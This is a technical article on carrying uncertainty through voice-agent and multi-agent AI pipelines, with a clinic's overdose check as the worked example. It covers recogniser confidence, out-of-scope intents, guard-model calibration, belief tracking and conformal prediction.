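Suppose a caller says a twenty-word sentence, and the recogniser assigns a confidence of 0.99 to nineteen of the words and 0.40 to the tablet count. The average is 0.96, so a check based on the average will let the call through. Kuhn and colleagues found that average confidence tracked the accuracy of a whole transcript quite well (correlations of 0.42 to 0.88 in absolute value), while a single word's confidence tracked its correctness less closely (0.27 to 0.54). But the clinic's rule depends on whether the tablet count is correct, which the average doesn't show.

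Recognisers need to be tested on such values directly, because word error rate is a poor guide to how well they preserve them. This holds beyond the two recognisers that Zhong and Bezzam compared. In *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) ran 19 recognisers on 300 recordings that contained 1,482 exact values, such as amounts, email addresses and file paths. The rank correlation between word error rate and value preservation was only −0.28, where −1 would mean that systems with lower error rates always preserved more values. The system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, came twelfth for preserving values. The best system preserved 91.8% of them, but 31.3% of its recordings still had at least one wrong. The systems preserved numbers and measurements much better than web addresses, but a wrong number or measurement can be a severe error. One failure described in the scoring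 rules turns 500 milligrams into 500 micrograms, a thousandfold difference.

Researchers have begun to score such values separately. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) reports an error rate for sums of money alone, because those words determine what a deal costs. In *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026), a name or medical term counts as correct only if every word is correct. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares numbers character by character, since 0.1 mg and 11.1 mg are very different doses. It is more lenient with names and would accept "Bryan Adam" for "Bryan Adams", but a clinic that uses the name to find a patient's record needs a stricter check.

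The clinic's staff can measure confidence in the same way. They take past calls with known tablet counts, record the recogniser's confidence in the count alone, and calculate its calibration and equal error rate. The unit and the word "not" need separate figures, since an error in either can reverse the verdict. Large counts also need separate figures because they are rare.

### Requests outside every known intent

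An intent classifier that uses softmax has to divide all its probability among the intents on its list. Suppose a clinic's list is "question about a medicine", "book an appointment" and "pay a bill". A caller who says "my husband won't wake up" will still get one of these labels, perhaps "book an appointment" at 0.95. That figure means only that the label fits better than the other two. Calibration on ordinary calls won't reveal this problem, because so few of them fall outside the list.

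The simplest remedy is to add a label for requests that fit none of the known intents. A trained classifier needs examples of these requests, but a language model can follow a description of the label in its prompt. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) uses a prompt that lists the possible intents, defines an out-of-scope label and includes the preceding turns of the conversation.

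Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared both approaches on a public dataset with 150 intents and 1,000 requests that fit none of them. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on labelled examples and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the list of labels. The last column is derived from their published scores.

| System | Known requests labelled correctly | Out-of-scope requests detected | Out-of-scope labels that were right |
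|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 90.7% | 36.4% | about 89% |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | about 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | about 84% |

RoBERTa was almost always right when it used the out-of-scope label, but it missed 42% of the requests that should have had it. Claude Haiku found far more of them but made more mistakes on ordinary requests. Part of this difference comes from how readily each system applies the label. A team could make RoBERTa apply it more readily, but the comparison doesn't show how much that would reduce the difference. For the clinic, sending an ordinary call to a person does much less harm than booking an appointment for an emergency, which favours the system that detects more out-of-scope requests.

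RoBERTa was much faster, however, taking 2.4 milliseconds per request while Claude Haiku took about a second. Rodrigues and Vas suggest using the fast classifier for clear cases and a language model when confidence is low or the transcript is poor. This works only if the classifier has low confidence on unfamiliar requests, which is in doubt.

Tests for this should include requests that resemble known intents, such as "I can't make my appointment because I've taken too many pills". Developers can also leave one intent out of training and see how the classifier labels those requests. Rodrigues and Vas left out half, training RoBERTa on 75 intents and testing it on the other 75. It scored 0% because it could only output labels from its training list. A safety team would learn more from how confident those wrong answers were and how many hazardous calls received a label that skips the check.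 The test requests should also go through the clinic's real recogniser, because garbled words can make an ordinary request look unfamiliar or an emergency look routine.

### Guard models

A *guard model* is a language model that reads a request or a reply and labels it safe or unsafe. Its confidence normally comes from the probabilities it gives those two words, rescaled to add up to 1. Like the intent classifier's confidence, this number doesn't account for errors in the transcript, so the pipeline as a whole can be miscalibrated even when the guard model is calibrated.

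The first broad study of guard models' confidence was *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, October 2024), which tested nine guards on twelve test sets. Most were overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for requests and 11.4% for replies. On requests reworded to get past safeguards, WildGuard still classified well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Temperature scaling helped only a little. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small data set and applied it to the rest, and one guard's average error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5% after scaling.

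Hu's September 2026 study got much better results from the same method, probably because its fitting and test data came from the same sources. It fitted one temperature per model on half of a pool of about 1,400 items and tested it on the other half. Calibration error for the six general-purpose models fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so a temperature fitted to one model could be far off for another. The scaling did not change any verdicts or the order in which each model's confidence scores ranked its errors.

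A guard can have low calibration error and still be unsafe. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo 2 had the lowest calibration error (12.7%) but the highest miss rate (54% of harmful content). Its calibration error was 6.3% on harmless items and 31.0% on harmful ones. Developers should measure calibration separately on hazardous cases, even though those cases won't be labelled when the check runs. On average, the four dedicated guards in the study had better calibration and fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses resemble the intent classifier's problem with requests outside its list.

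Discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct outputs from errors, determines how much a human reviewer can help. When Hu sent the least confident half of the items to review, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2. For OLMo 2 it was still 24.7%, because many of its errors had high confidence.

Newer guard models can still be overconfident. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found that Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe content better than any other guard they tested, yet often gave wrong verdicts at more than 90% confidence. Their alternative hides parts of the text and compares how well a model can restore them if the text is assumed to be safe and if it is assumed to be unsafe. Its average calibration error was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, and it classified content about as well as the best of the other guards. *ProbGuard* (2026)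 estimates risk from the guarded model's probabilities before that model finishes its reply, and also reports better calibration than existing guards on nearly all its tests.

Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts to the guards a few words at a time. The guards' confidence that a prompt was unsafe often jumped from low to nearly certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, even if the rest of the sentence made it harmless. In a voice system, one misheard word could cause the same jump. A developer can test for this by inserting word confusions from the system's own recogniser into harmless transcripts and recording how far the guard's confidence moves.

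## Carrying uncertainty forward to the check

Well-calibrated confidence helps the clinic little if the check receives only the word "six". Suppose the check instead receives all three readings with their probabilities, and returns a probability of hazard for each rather than a yes or no. It returns 0.02 for "six", because the caller might have stronger tablets than usual, 0.95 for "sixteen", because the caller might have spread them over several days, and 0.98 for "sixty".

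The probability of a hazard given the audio is a sum over the readings $r$:

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{audio}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{audio})\,P(\text{hazard} \mid r)$$

For this caller, that gives

$$0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.15 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 0.2075$$

or about 0.21. The top reading alone gives 0.02, a tenth of that. Whether 0.21 justifies a transfer depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost.

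A check that returns only yes or no can use the same formula, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The sum is then the total probability of the readings it would block, here 0.20.

The developer has to average the check's outputs, not its inputs. If the recogniser assigns a probability of 0.90 to "six" and 0.10 to "sixteen", the average count is 7, which is under the clinic's limit of 8. A check that used this average would pass the call, despite a one-in-ten chance that the caller took sixteen.

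### When the sum is wrong

The formula assumes that the sound of the call gives no information about danger beyond what the words give. But a caller who slurs the word "six" may be in more danger than one who says it clearly. If slurred speech should raise the first output from 0.02 to 0.30, the true total is 0.43, about twice what the sum gives. The developer can reduce this error by giving the check some measure of how the caller sounds.

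The true reading also has to be on the list. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reports that when a telephone system's top reading was wrong, the right one was further down the list only about half the time. Some probability should therefore go to "none of these". In one of Williams's examples, a recogniser gives 0.7 to Austin and 0.1 to Boston, and he divides the remaining 0.2 among the 98 other cities it can recognise, about 0.002 each.

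The probabilities of the clinic's three readings add up to 1, which leaves none for a count that isn't on the list. If staff find that the true count is missing from the list on 10% of calls, they can scale the three probabilities down to 0.72, 0.135 and 0.045 and give 0.10 to "none of these". The hazard probability is then 0.19 if the unlisted readings are all harmless and 0.29 if they are all overdoses. Staff can narrow this range by finding out what share of past calls with a missing count were overdoses.

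Calibration affects the result even more in this example. If the recogniser is overconfident and its scores need a temperature of 2, the probabilities of the three readings become 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, and the hazard probability rises to about 0.40. The check's outputs also need to be calibrated, which is harder for unlikely readings because they may be garbled sentences unlike anything in the calibration data.

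### Average, worst case or sampling

The sum is a weighted average of the check's outputs. A *worst-case* rule takes the highest output among the plausible readings. If a reading counts as plausible at a probability of 0.10 or more, the plausible readings are "six" and "sixteen", and the result is 0.95. This rule needs only a list of plausible readings, not their exact probabilities. Some robot shields take a similar worst case over the possible states of the world.

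But the result depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.16, only "six" remains and the result falls to 0.02. A cut-off can also remove a hazard that is split among several readings. If "sixteen", "seventeen" and "eighteen" each have a probability of 0.04, a cut-off of 0.05 removes all three, although their total is 0.12. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes the same fault in dialogue systems that merged unlikely interpretations to save computing time. The better systems added up the probability of each value before discarding the unlikely ones. The clinic can likewise add up the probabilities of all counts above 8 before applying a cut-off.

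*Sampling* repeatedly draws one reading at random, according to the probabilities, and sends it through the classifier, the planner and the check. The share of runs that end in a hazard estimates the same quantity as the sum. This helps when several components are uncertain, since five readings, four intents and three plans make 60 combinations. It also keeps each run consistent, because every component works from the same reading. The sampled runs must not carry out any actions, and a run in which the classifier skips the check should count as unresolved, not safe.

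A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate. If each run ends in a yes or no and the true value is 0.21, the standard error is 0.13 with 10 runs and 0.04 with 100. About one in ten sets of 10 runs would contain no hazard.

| Rule | Cost | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | One check per reading | About one check, if the checks run in parallel | Depends on the threshold for a transfer |
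| Worst case | One check per plausible reading | The same, or less if the program stops at the first hazard | Usually the most, since one unlikely reading is enough |
| Sampling | All later components, once per run | About one full run, if the runs are parallel | Like the average, plus errors from chance |

For a rule as simple as the clinic's, checking every reading costs almost nothing. For a guard model, each reading means another model call.

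The average and the worst case differ most when the dangerous reading is unlikely. Suppose that in each of 100 calls the recogniser gives "six" a probability of 0.97 and "sixteen" a probability of 0.03. The sum for each call is 0.048, so about 5 of the 100 are hazards. A worst-case rule that includes every reading above 0.02 would transfer all 100 calls and cause about 95 false alarms. An average rule that transfers calls at 0.10 or more would transfer none and miss all the hazards.

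### When the interface passes only text

All three methods need more than one reading. If the interface passes only the text "six", the program has nothing to average or compare. It can still run the later components many times, but every run starts from "six", so agreement between runs is no evidence that the caller said "six".

Google's service returns a list of alternatives but scores only the first. A safety check can use that list for a worst-case rule, but not for a properly weighted average.

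With a text-only interface, the developer can still use a table of past errors. Suppose the true count was six in 96% of past calls transcribed as "six" and sixteen in the other 4%. Using these figures as the probabilities gives a sum of 0.057. This corrects the average risk but can't identify the doubtful calls, because every call transcribed as "six" gets 0.057, including the one whose risk was really 0.21.

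### Earlier work on pipelines and dialogue

Language processing researchers ran into this problem when they chained tools together, such as a tagger, which labels nouns and verbs, and a parser, which identifies how the words relate. In 2006, Finkel, Manning and Ng modelled such chains as Bayesian networks, which describe how each output depends on the others, and used random sampling to find the most likely final output.

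Bunescu (2008), in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, replaced the tagger's single best output with a sum over all its possible outputs, weighted by probability. This averages the parser's inputs, which would be a mistake with the clinic's threshold. It works here because the parser's score is linear, so averaging the inputs gives the same result as averaging the parser's scores.

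Computing the exact sum was impractical because some of the parser's features depended on the tags of four words, and 46 possible tags give about 4.5 million combinations for each pair of words. Bunescu therefore ignored unlikely tags and treated most tags as independent. Parsing accuracy rose only from 88.51% to 88.70%. The tagger was already 96.25% accurate, so there were few errors to recover from, and Bunescu reports larger gains when the earlier components are weaker. The clinic's gain should likewise depend on how often the top reading is wrong in calls about overdoses.

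Researchers on spoken dialogue extended the idea across the turns of a conversation. Their systems kept a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each thing the caller might want, and updated it after every answer. The framework behind this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. If the caller's goal $g$ stays the same, the update is

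$$b_{\text{new}}(g) \propto P(o \mid g)\, b_{\text{old}}(g)$$

where $b$ is the belief and $o$ is the recogniser's latest output. Suppose the clinic's agent asks for the number of tablets twice, and that all three counts were equally likely beforehand:

| Count | First answer | Second answer | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Sixteen | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Sixty | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

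"Sixteen" is now the most likely count, even though it was never the top reading. A system that kept only the top reading each time would have received "sixty" and then "six". In a simulated travel-booking task, Williams found that tracking beliefs worked better than tracking a single goal, and that the advantage grew with the rate of speech errors.

The update treats the two answers as independent evidence, but they may not be independent. If a bad line cuts off the end of "sixteen" both times, the recogniser might return the original probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for both answers. The belief in "six" then rises to 0.96 and the hazard probability falls from 0.21 to 0.06, although the second answer only repeated the first error.

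Computing time was the main obstacle for these systems. Four details with 1,000 possible values each make $10^{12}$ possible goals, so developers had to group or discard most of them. A check that tracks one tablet count has far fewer possibilities to consider. Young and colleagues also describe a simple way to upgrade an existing system by running several copies of it in parallel, each with a different interpretation of what the caller said.

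### Why later steps look confident

Language model agents may take dozens of steps, each using the results of earlier ones. If an earlier step produced a note that says "took 6 tablets", a later step that uses the note can be 99% confident in its own result even if the note is in doubt. Like the confidence of the clinic's intent classifier, that figure leaves out any uncertainty about the input.

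In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in which an agent misreads a screen and then reasons confidently from the mistake. They sort uncertainty by source: ambiguous requests, missing knowledge, unreliable tools or surroundings, errors that build up over earlier steps, and errors that one agent passes to another. They warn that a doubtful guess saved in an agent's memory can later look like a fact unless the agent stores its confidence with the entry. The clinic's agent should therefore record all three counts and their probabilities in its notes.

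Multiplying the confidence figures of all the steps can give the wrong chance that they all succeed, even when each figure is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time, so the product is 0.25. The true chance that both succeed is 0.50 if a single coin toss makes them succeed or fail together, and 0 if the toss makes exactly one of them succeed. The product is exact only if each figure is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did.

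Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success can overestimate or underestimate the chance that the whole run succeeds. In tests on chains of questions, the product was too high because the individual steps were overconfident. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks, multiplying the steps' actual success rates gave too low a figure because successes tended to occur together. In tests of up to 50 steps with four models, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps hid some overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

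### Separating inherited uncertainty from new uncertainty

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, estimate how much of a step's uncertainty comes from earlier decisions. For two decisions $y_1$ and $y_2$, the split is

$$H(y_2) = H(y_2 \mid y_1) + I(y_2; y_1)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy that remains at the second step when the first decision is known. The second term, the inherited part, is the mutual information, or how much knowing the first decision reduces uncertainty about the second decision.

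In the clinic, let $y_1$ be the transcript and $y_2$ the planner's choice. Suppose the planner always gives advice after "six" and always transfers the call after "sixteen" or "sixty". The planner's choice is certain for any one transcript, so the first term is 0. Over all three readings, it gives advice with probability 0.80 and transfers with probability 0.20, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. A measure that covers only the planner's own step would miss this uncertainty, because all of it is inherited from the transcript.

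Calculating the uncertainty exactly for a long task would require exploring every path the agent could take. UProp instead samples 10 runs, with 10 candidate decisions at each step. It adds more inherited uncertainty to later steps when the candidates at one step differ more from the decision the agent follows.

Duan and colleagues tested five language models on tasks in a Linux operating system and on questions that required several searches of Wikipedia. They measured how well each method's uncertainty score separated failures from successes:

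| Task | AUC for UProp | AUC for the best single-step method |
|---|---|---|
| Linux tasks | 0.771 | 0.748 |
| Wikipedia questions | 0.628 | 0.593 |

These are averages over the five models, and the single-step scores are also averaged over the steps of each run. Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered its Linux scores by 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points. That drop overstates what the inherited part adds, because the reduced version did worse than ordinary entropy averaged over the steps, which the full UProp beat by only about 2 points.

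The inherited part also made up most of the uncertainty after the first few steps, partly because the definition adds a term for each earlier decision.

UProp would need changes before the clinic could use it. It compares decisions by how similar their text is, on the assumption that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. But "I took six tablets" and "I took sixteen tablets" are nearly identical as text, and only the second is over the limit. UProp also samples only the agent's own decisions, so it would treat a wrong transcript as certain unless the developer sampled from the recogniser too. Using 10 runs with 10 candidates each requires 100 model outputs per step, which is a lot for a live phone call. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may cause delays.

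### Uncertainty in groups of agents

In some systems, several agents work on a problem and another combines their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, represent such a system as a graph, with an arrow from each output to every later output that uses it. They then calculate the probability $r_v$ that output $v$ is wrong:

$$r_v = 1 - (1 - u_v)\prod_p (1 - \alpha_{pv}\, r_p)$$

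Here $u_v$ is the probability that the agent makes a new error, $r_p$ is the probability that an earlier output $p$ is wrong, and $\alpha_{pv}$ is the probability that the agent accepts $p$ when $p$ is wrong. An output is right only if its agent makes no new error and accepts no earlier one. The agents themselves rate how far they accept each input.

One of their examples is a word problem about four painters who each work three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks. The correct answer is 189 hours each. Two agents divided this by four and answered 47.25, and a third got it right. Their uncertainties were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05. The agent that combined the answers accepted the two wrong ones at 0.90 and the right one at 0.30, and answered 47.25 with an uncertainty of only 0.10. The formula gives

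$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.82 \times 0.73 \times 0.985 = 0.469$$

which is a much better warning.

Liu and colleagues tested this on arithmetic, medical questions and programming, mostly with groups of four agents running on small open models. Compared with using only the last agent's uncertainty, their method raised the AUC for final answers by a median of about 7% (relative). The results varied widely. In one arithmetic test the AUC rose from 0.505 to 0.680, and in another it fell from 0.564 to 0.541.

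The acceptance ratings tracked how errors spread. When an earlier answer was wrong, agents with the lowest ratings repeated the error 5% of the time, and those with the highest repeated it 97% of the time. But with one of the models, setting every acceptance to 1 lowered the AUC by less than a point in seven of nine comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from passing on the earlier uncertainty, which doesn't require ratings. The method also takes much less compute than UProp because it runs the system only once.

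The formula's main weakness is that it treats errors from different inputs as independent. Suppose two agents in the clinic work from the same transcript, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, and neither makes any new errors. A third agent accepts both answers. The formula gives an error probability of $1 - 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$ because it counts the same transcription error twice. The true probability is still 0.20, so a check that relied on the formula would raise too many false alarms.

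Counting votes fails in the opposite direction. If three agents receive the same wrong transcript, they will probably agree, and a check that counts their agreement as three separate confirmations will assign far too much confidence to the result. Lin and colleagues point out that perfectly correlated votes provide only as much evidence as one vote.

The PropUQ-MAS formula also estimates the chance of an error, which differs from the chance of a hazard because some wrong transcripts still lead to a transfer. To tell which errors create a hazard, the program has to keep the alternative counts and run the check on each one.

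## Calibrating the whole pipeline

Suppose the clinic's recogniser, intent classifier and tablet check are each right on 90% of calls, and their errors are independent. The share of calls on which all three are right is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or 72.9%. If the errors are not independent, the share can be anywhere from 70% (no two components ever fail on the same call) to 90% (they always fail together). The three separate figures are identical in all of these cases, so a developer can't calculate the reliability of the whole pipeline from them.

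The check's own 90% is also likely to be too high for real callers, because it usually comes from tests on correct transcripts.

Baral (2026), in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, measured what dependence between errors can do. In this simulation, a robot has to cross the path of a moving obstacle. One module estimates the obstacle's position, with a standard error of 0.30 metres, and another estimates its speed, with a standard error of 0.20 metres per second. The robot predicts the position three seconds ahead by adding three times the speed to the current position. If the errors are independent, the prediction's standard error is

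$$\sqrt{0.30^2 + (3 \times 0.20)^2} = 0.67 \text{ metres}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the two errors usually have the same sign and the true figure is 0.88 metres. A 95% interval that assumed independence contained the obstacle 86.46% of the time. With a correlation of −0.9, the errors mostly cancel, and the same interval contained the obstacle 99.98% of the time. The coverage of each module's own intervals stayed within 0.06 percentage points of 95% throughout.

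No formula can fix this using only the two modules' reports. The reports are the same for both correlations, so any formula gives the same interval for both, and that interval must be wrong for at least one. The correlation has to be estimated from cases where both errors are known. With 250 such cases, Baral's estimated intervals came within two percentage points of 95% coverage in over 92% of repeated trials.

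At a correlation of 0.9, ignoring the dependence raised collisions from 8.7 to 39.7 per 10,000 runs. At −0.9, using the true correlation instead of ignoring the dependence raised them from 1.7 to 164. Calibration made the risk estimate accurate, but the robot still moved whenever that estimate was below 5%. This limit determined how much risk it took, and at −0.9 the more accurate estimates let it move more often.

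### Split conformal prediction, step by step

If a developer has labelled cases from the whole pipeline, conformal prediction can give a coverage guarantee without a model of how the errors depend on each other. The clinic's earlier example, with 500 past calls, used the most common version, *split* conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out in four steps. Here they are for a clinic that wants 80% coverage and has nine past calls with known tablet counts:

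1. Start with the model's own measure of doubt, here the recogniser's probability for each reading.
2. Define a score that is high when the model is badly wrong. The clinic uses one minus the probability that the recogniser gave to the true count.
3. Sort the scores of the past calls and find the threshold. Suppose they are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30, 0.86 and 0.97. The position is (9 + 1) × 0.80 = 8, rounded up if necessary, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.86.
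4. For a new call, keep every reading with a score of at most 0.86, which means a probability of at least 0.14. For the caller with 0.80 on "six", 0.15 on "sixteen" and 0.05 on "sixty", the set is "six or sixteen".

If the ten calls are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new call's score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being at or below the threshold, in which case the set contains the true count. This probability holds even with a bad recogniser, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

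With a target of 90%, the threshold would be 0.97 and "sixty" would stay in the set as well. A target of 95% would require a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the clinic would have to keep every possible count.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give a poor threshold. With nine calls and an 80% target, the true coverage has about a 7% chance of being below 60%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

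The score in step 2 has to use the true count. A score of one minus the probability of the recogniser's top reading would measure only the recogniser's confidence, which can be very high even when the number is wrong.

### Average coverage and the hardest cases

Coverage can be right on average but very poor for the cases that matter. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups that make up 90% and 10% of people. If the sets always contain the truth for the larger group and never for the smaller one, coverage is exactly 90%. Likewise, if one in ten of the clinic's callers has taken an overdose, sets with a 90% guarantee could omit the true count for every one of those callers.

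One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, for example with one threshold for daytime calls and another for the night line. This requires knowing each caller's group in advance, so the clinic can't do it for callers who have taken an overdose.

The clinic can instead use *class-conditional* conformal prediction, which sets a threshold for each class of true answer. It computes one threshold from past calls with true counts of 8 or less and another from past overdoses, then compares each reading with the threshold for that reading's class. If the overdose threshold is 0.97, any count above 8 stays in the set if its probability is at least 0.03. Among callers who have taken an overdose, the set will then contain the true count at the chosen rate. This rate is still an average over overdoses, and it may be lower for callers with strong accents. Without further assumptions, no method can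 guarantee the rate for every kind of input.

### Bounding the system's error from its parts

Labelled data for the whole pipeline is often scarce. A team may have recordings with correct transcripts from one project and transcripts with correct verdicts from another, but no recordings with correct verdicts. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023) first applied conformal prediction to this problem in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, for two modules in sequence with a numerical final output.

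Let $x$ be the raw input, $y$ the true intermediate value and $z$ the true final answer. The upstream module $\hat f$ estimates $y$ from $x$, and the downstream module $\hat g$ estimates $z$ from whatever it receives. Gong and colleagues define two errors:

$$U = |\hat g(\hat f(x)) - \hat g(y)| \qquad W = |\hat g(y) - z|$$

$U$ is how far the upstream error moves the final output. $W$ is the downstream module's error when its input is perfect. The error of the whole system, $S = |\hat g(\hat f(x)) - z|$, is at most $U + W$ by the triangle inequality.

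For example, suppose a warehouse robot's detector locates a worker, and a later module calculates how far the robot can safely drive. The system outputs 5.0 metres. The later module would have output 4.4 metres if given the worker's true position, and the correct distance is 4.1 metres. Then $U$ is 0.6, $W$ is 0.3, and the system's error is 0.9, which is exactly their sum. If the two errors had opposite signs, the system's error would be smaller than $U + W$.

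The team can measure $U$ using only the upstream data and $W$ using only the downstream data. It can't add them case by case, because they come from different cases, so it works with quantiles. Write $Q_p(A)$ for the value that $A$ stays at or below in a share $p$ of cases, and let $\varepsilon$ be the total share of cases in which the interval may miss the truth. The team divides $\varepsilon$ into $\varepsilon_U$ and $\varepsilon_W$. $U$ exceeds its limit in at most a share $\varepsilon_U$ of cases, and $W$ exceeds its limit in at most $\varepsilon_W$. Even if these are all different cases, they add up to no more than $\varepsilon$. In all the others, the system's error is at most the sum of the limits. Since this is true for every way of dividing $\varepsilon$, the team can use the smallest sum:

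$$Q_{1-\varepsilon}(S) \le \min_{\varepsilon_U + \varepsilon_W = \varepsilon} \left[\, Q_{1-\varepsilon_U}(U) + Q_{1-\varepsilon_W}(W) \,\right]$$

With made-up limits for the robot and a total of 10%, the calculation looks like this:

| Allowed for $U$ | Allowed for $W$ | Limit on $U$ | Limit on $W$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.90 m | 0.30 m | 1.20 m |
| 5% | 5% | 0.60 m | 0.40 m | 1.00 m |
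| 8% | 2% | 0.50 m | 0.65 m | 1.15 m |

The robot would add and subtract 1.00 metre. The bound holds no matter how $U$ and $W$ depend on each other, but both data sets must describe the same population. Typed questions from a website may not represent what people say on the phone.

### The Matterport3D test

Gong and colleagues tried this on Matterport3D, a collection of indoor images. The upstream module estimated depth from each photograph, and the downstream module used two depth maps to predict how much the two views overlap. They used 500 cases for calibration and 5,000 for testing, with a target of 90%:

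| Calibration method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream module only, weighted for changed inputs | 27.5% | 0.33 |
| Downstream module only, adaptive | 19.6% | 0.30 |
| Whole system, end-to-end labels | 90.9% | 1.14 |
| Module-level data, one bound for all cases | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| Module-level data, with clustering | 90.8% | 1.22 |

Both downstream-only methods failed badly even though they can adjust for a change in the inputs. They calibrate against the right answer for the depth map the module received, so an interval around that answer can be far from the truth if the depth map is wrong.

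The bound from module-level data was safe but wide. To narrow it, Gong and colleagues grouped cases with similar intermediate values, matched each upstream group to the nearest downstream group, and computed a separate bound for each pair. This brought coverage close to the target, with intervals about 7% wider than those from end-to-end labels.

The clustered result was measured and comes with no guarantee. The clusters held about ten cases on average. If the largest of ten observed errors is used as a limit, the next error still has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. An interval with two such limits would miss 18% of cases when the target allows 10%, so the exact conformal rule would require an infinitely wide interval. Gong and colleagues also found that using too many clusters pushed coverage below the target.

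An overlap ratio normally lies between 0 and 1, so an interval 1.14 wide often excludes very little. The depth estimates were apparently so poor that calibrated intervals were nearly useless. Knowing this is still useful, because the downstream-only intervals looked precise but were wrong about three-quarters of the time.

### Splitting an error budget

The same reasoning extends to any number of stages, and to labels as well as numbers. In the *Bonferroni* method, the developer divides the total error budget among the stages. With a budget of 10% split equally among three stages, each stage may fail on 3.3% of cases, so each needs 96.7% coverage. Even if the failures never overlap, they affect at most 10% of cases. Each stage needs at least 29 calibration cases, because the conformal threshold is infinite with fewer.

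The method needs no assumption about dependence, but it gives more coverage than needed when failures coincide. If all three stages always failed on the same cases, the system would have 96.7% coverage when 90% was enough, and its sets would be larger than necessary. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) calls the correction generally very conservative. With only two events, the excess coverage can be small. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured 92.1% joint coverage where the Bonferroni bound was 90%.

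The guarantees for each stage still have to be combined into one about the final answer. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this for a system that retrieves passages and has a language model answer from them. It runs the language model on every passage in the retriever's set and pools the answers. If the retriever's set includes the right passage, and the model's answers from that passage include the right answer, the pooled set must contain the right answer. The clinic could give 5% of its budget to the recogniser and 5% to a guard model, then run the guard on every count in the recogniser's set.

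The shares don't have to be equal. Li and colleagues searched for the division that gave the smallest sets, using separate questions for the search so that the final calibration stayed valid. Their guarantee assumes that the right passage is among the top 20 and that the model gives a right answer at least once in 30 tries. They tested only on questions that met both conditions. The clinic couldn't make a similar assumption, because the true count is sometimes missing from the recogniser's list.

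### Calibrating the largest stage score

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) proposes replacing the separate budgets with a single threshold. All the stages pass it exactly when the largest of their scores does, so the developer takes the largest stage score from each calibration case and applies split conformal prediction once to those scores. If the clinic's three components score 0.15, 0.30 and 0.05 on a past call, that call contributes 0.30. Because the scores come from the same call, the calibration accounts for any dependence between them.

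The idea behind this reduction predates Kotte, who presents it as the first of its kind for multi-stage pipelines. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did the equivalent by calibrating the lowest confidence across all steps of a robot's plan. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Rank*, trace the underlying method to Westfall and Young's 1993 work on multiple testing.

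The test pipeline found names in news text, linked each to an entry in a knowledge base, and assigned it one of 18 types. With 1,000 calibration sentences and 500 test sentences, joint coverage was:

| Target | Each stage calibrated independently | Bonferroni | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

Kotte emphasises the middle row, where all three methods have an average set size of 1.083 and PASC has the highest coverage. The other rows make the result look much less certain.

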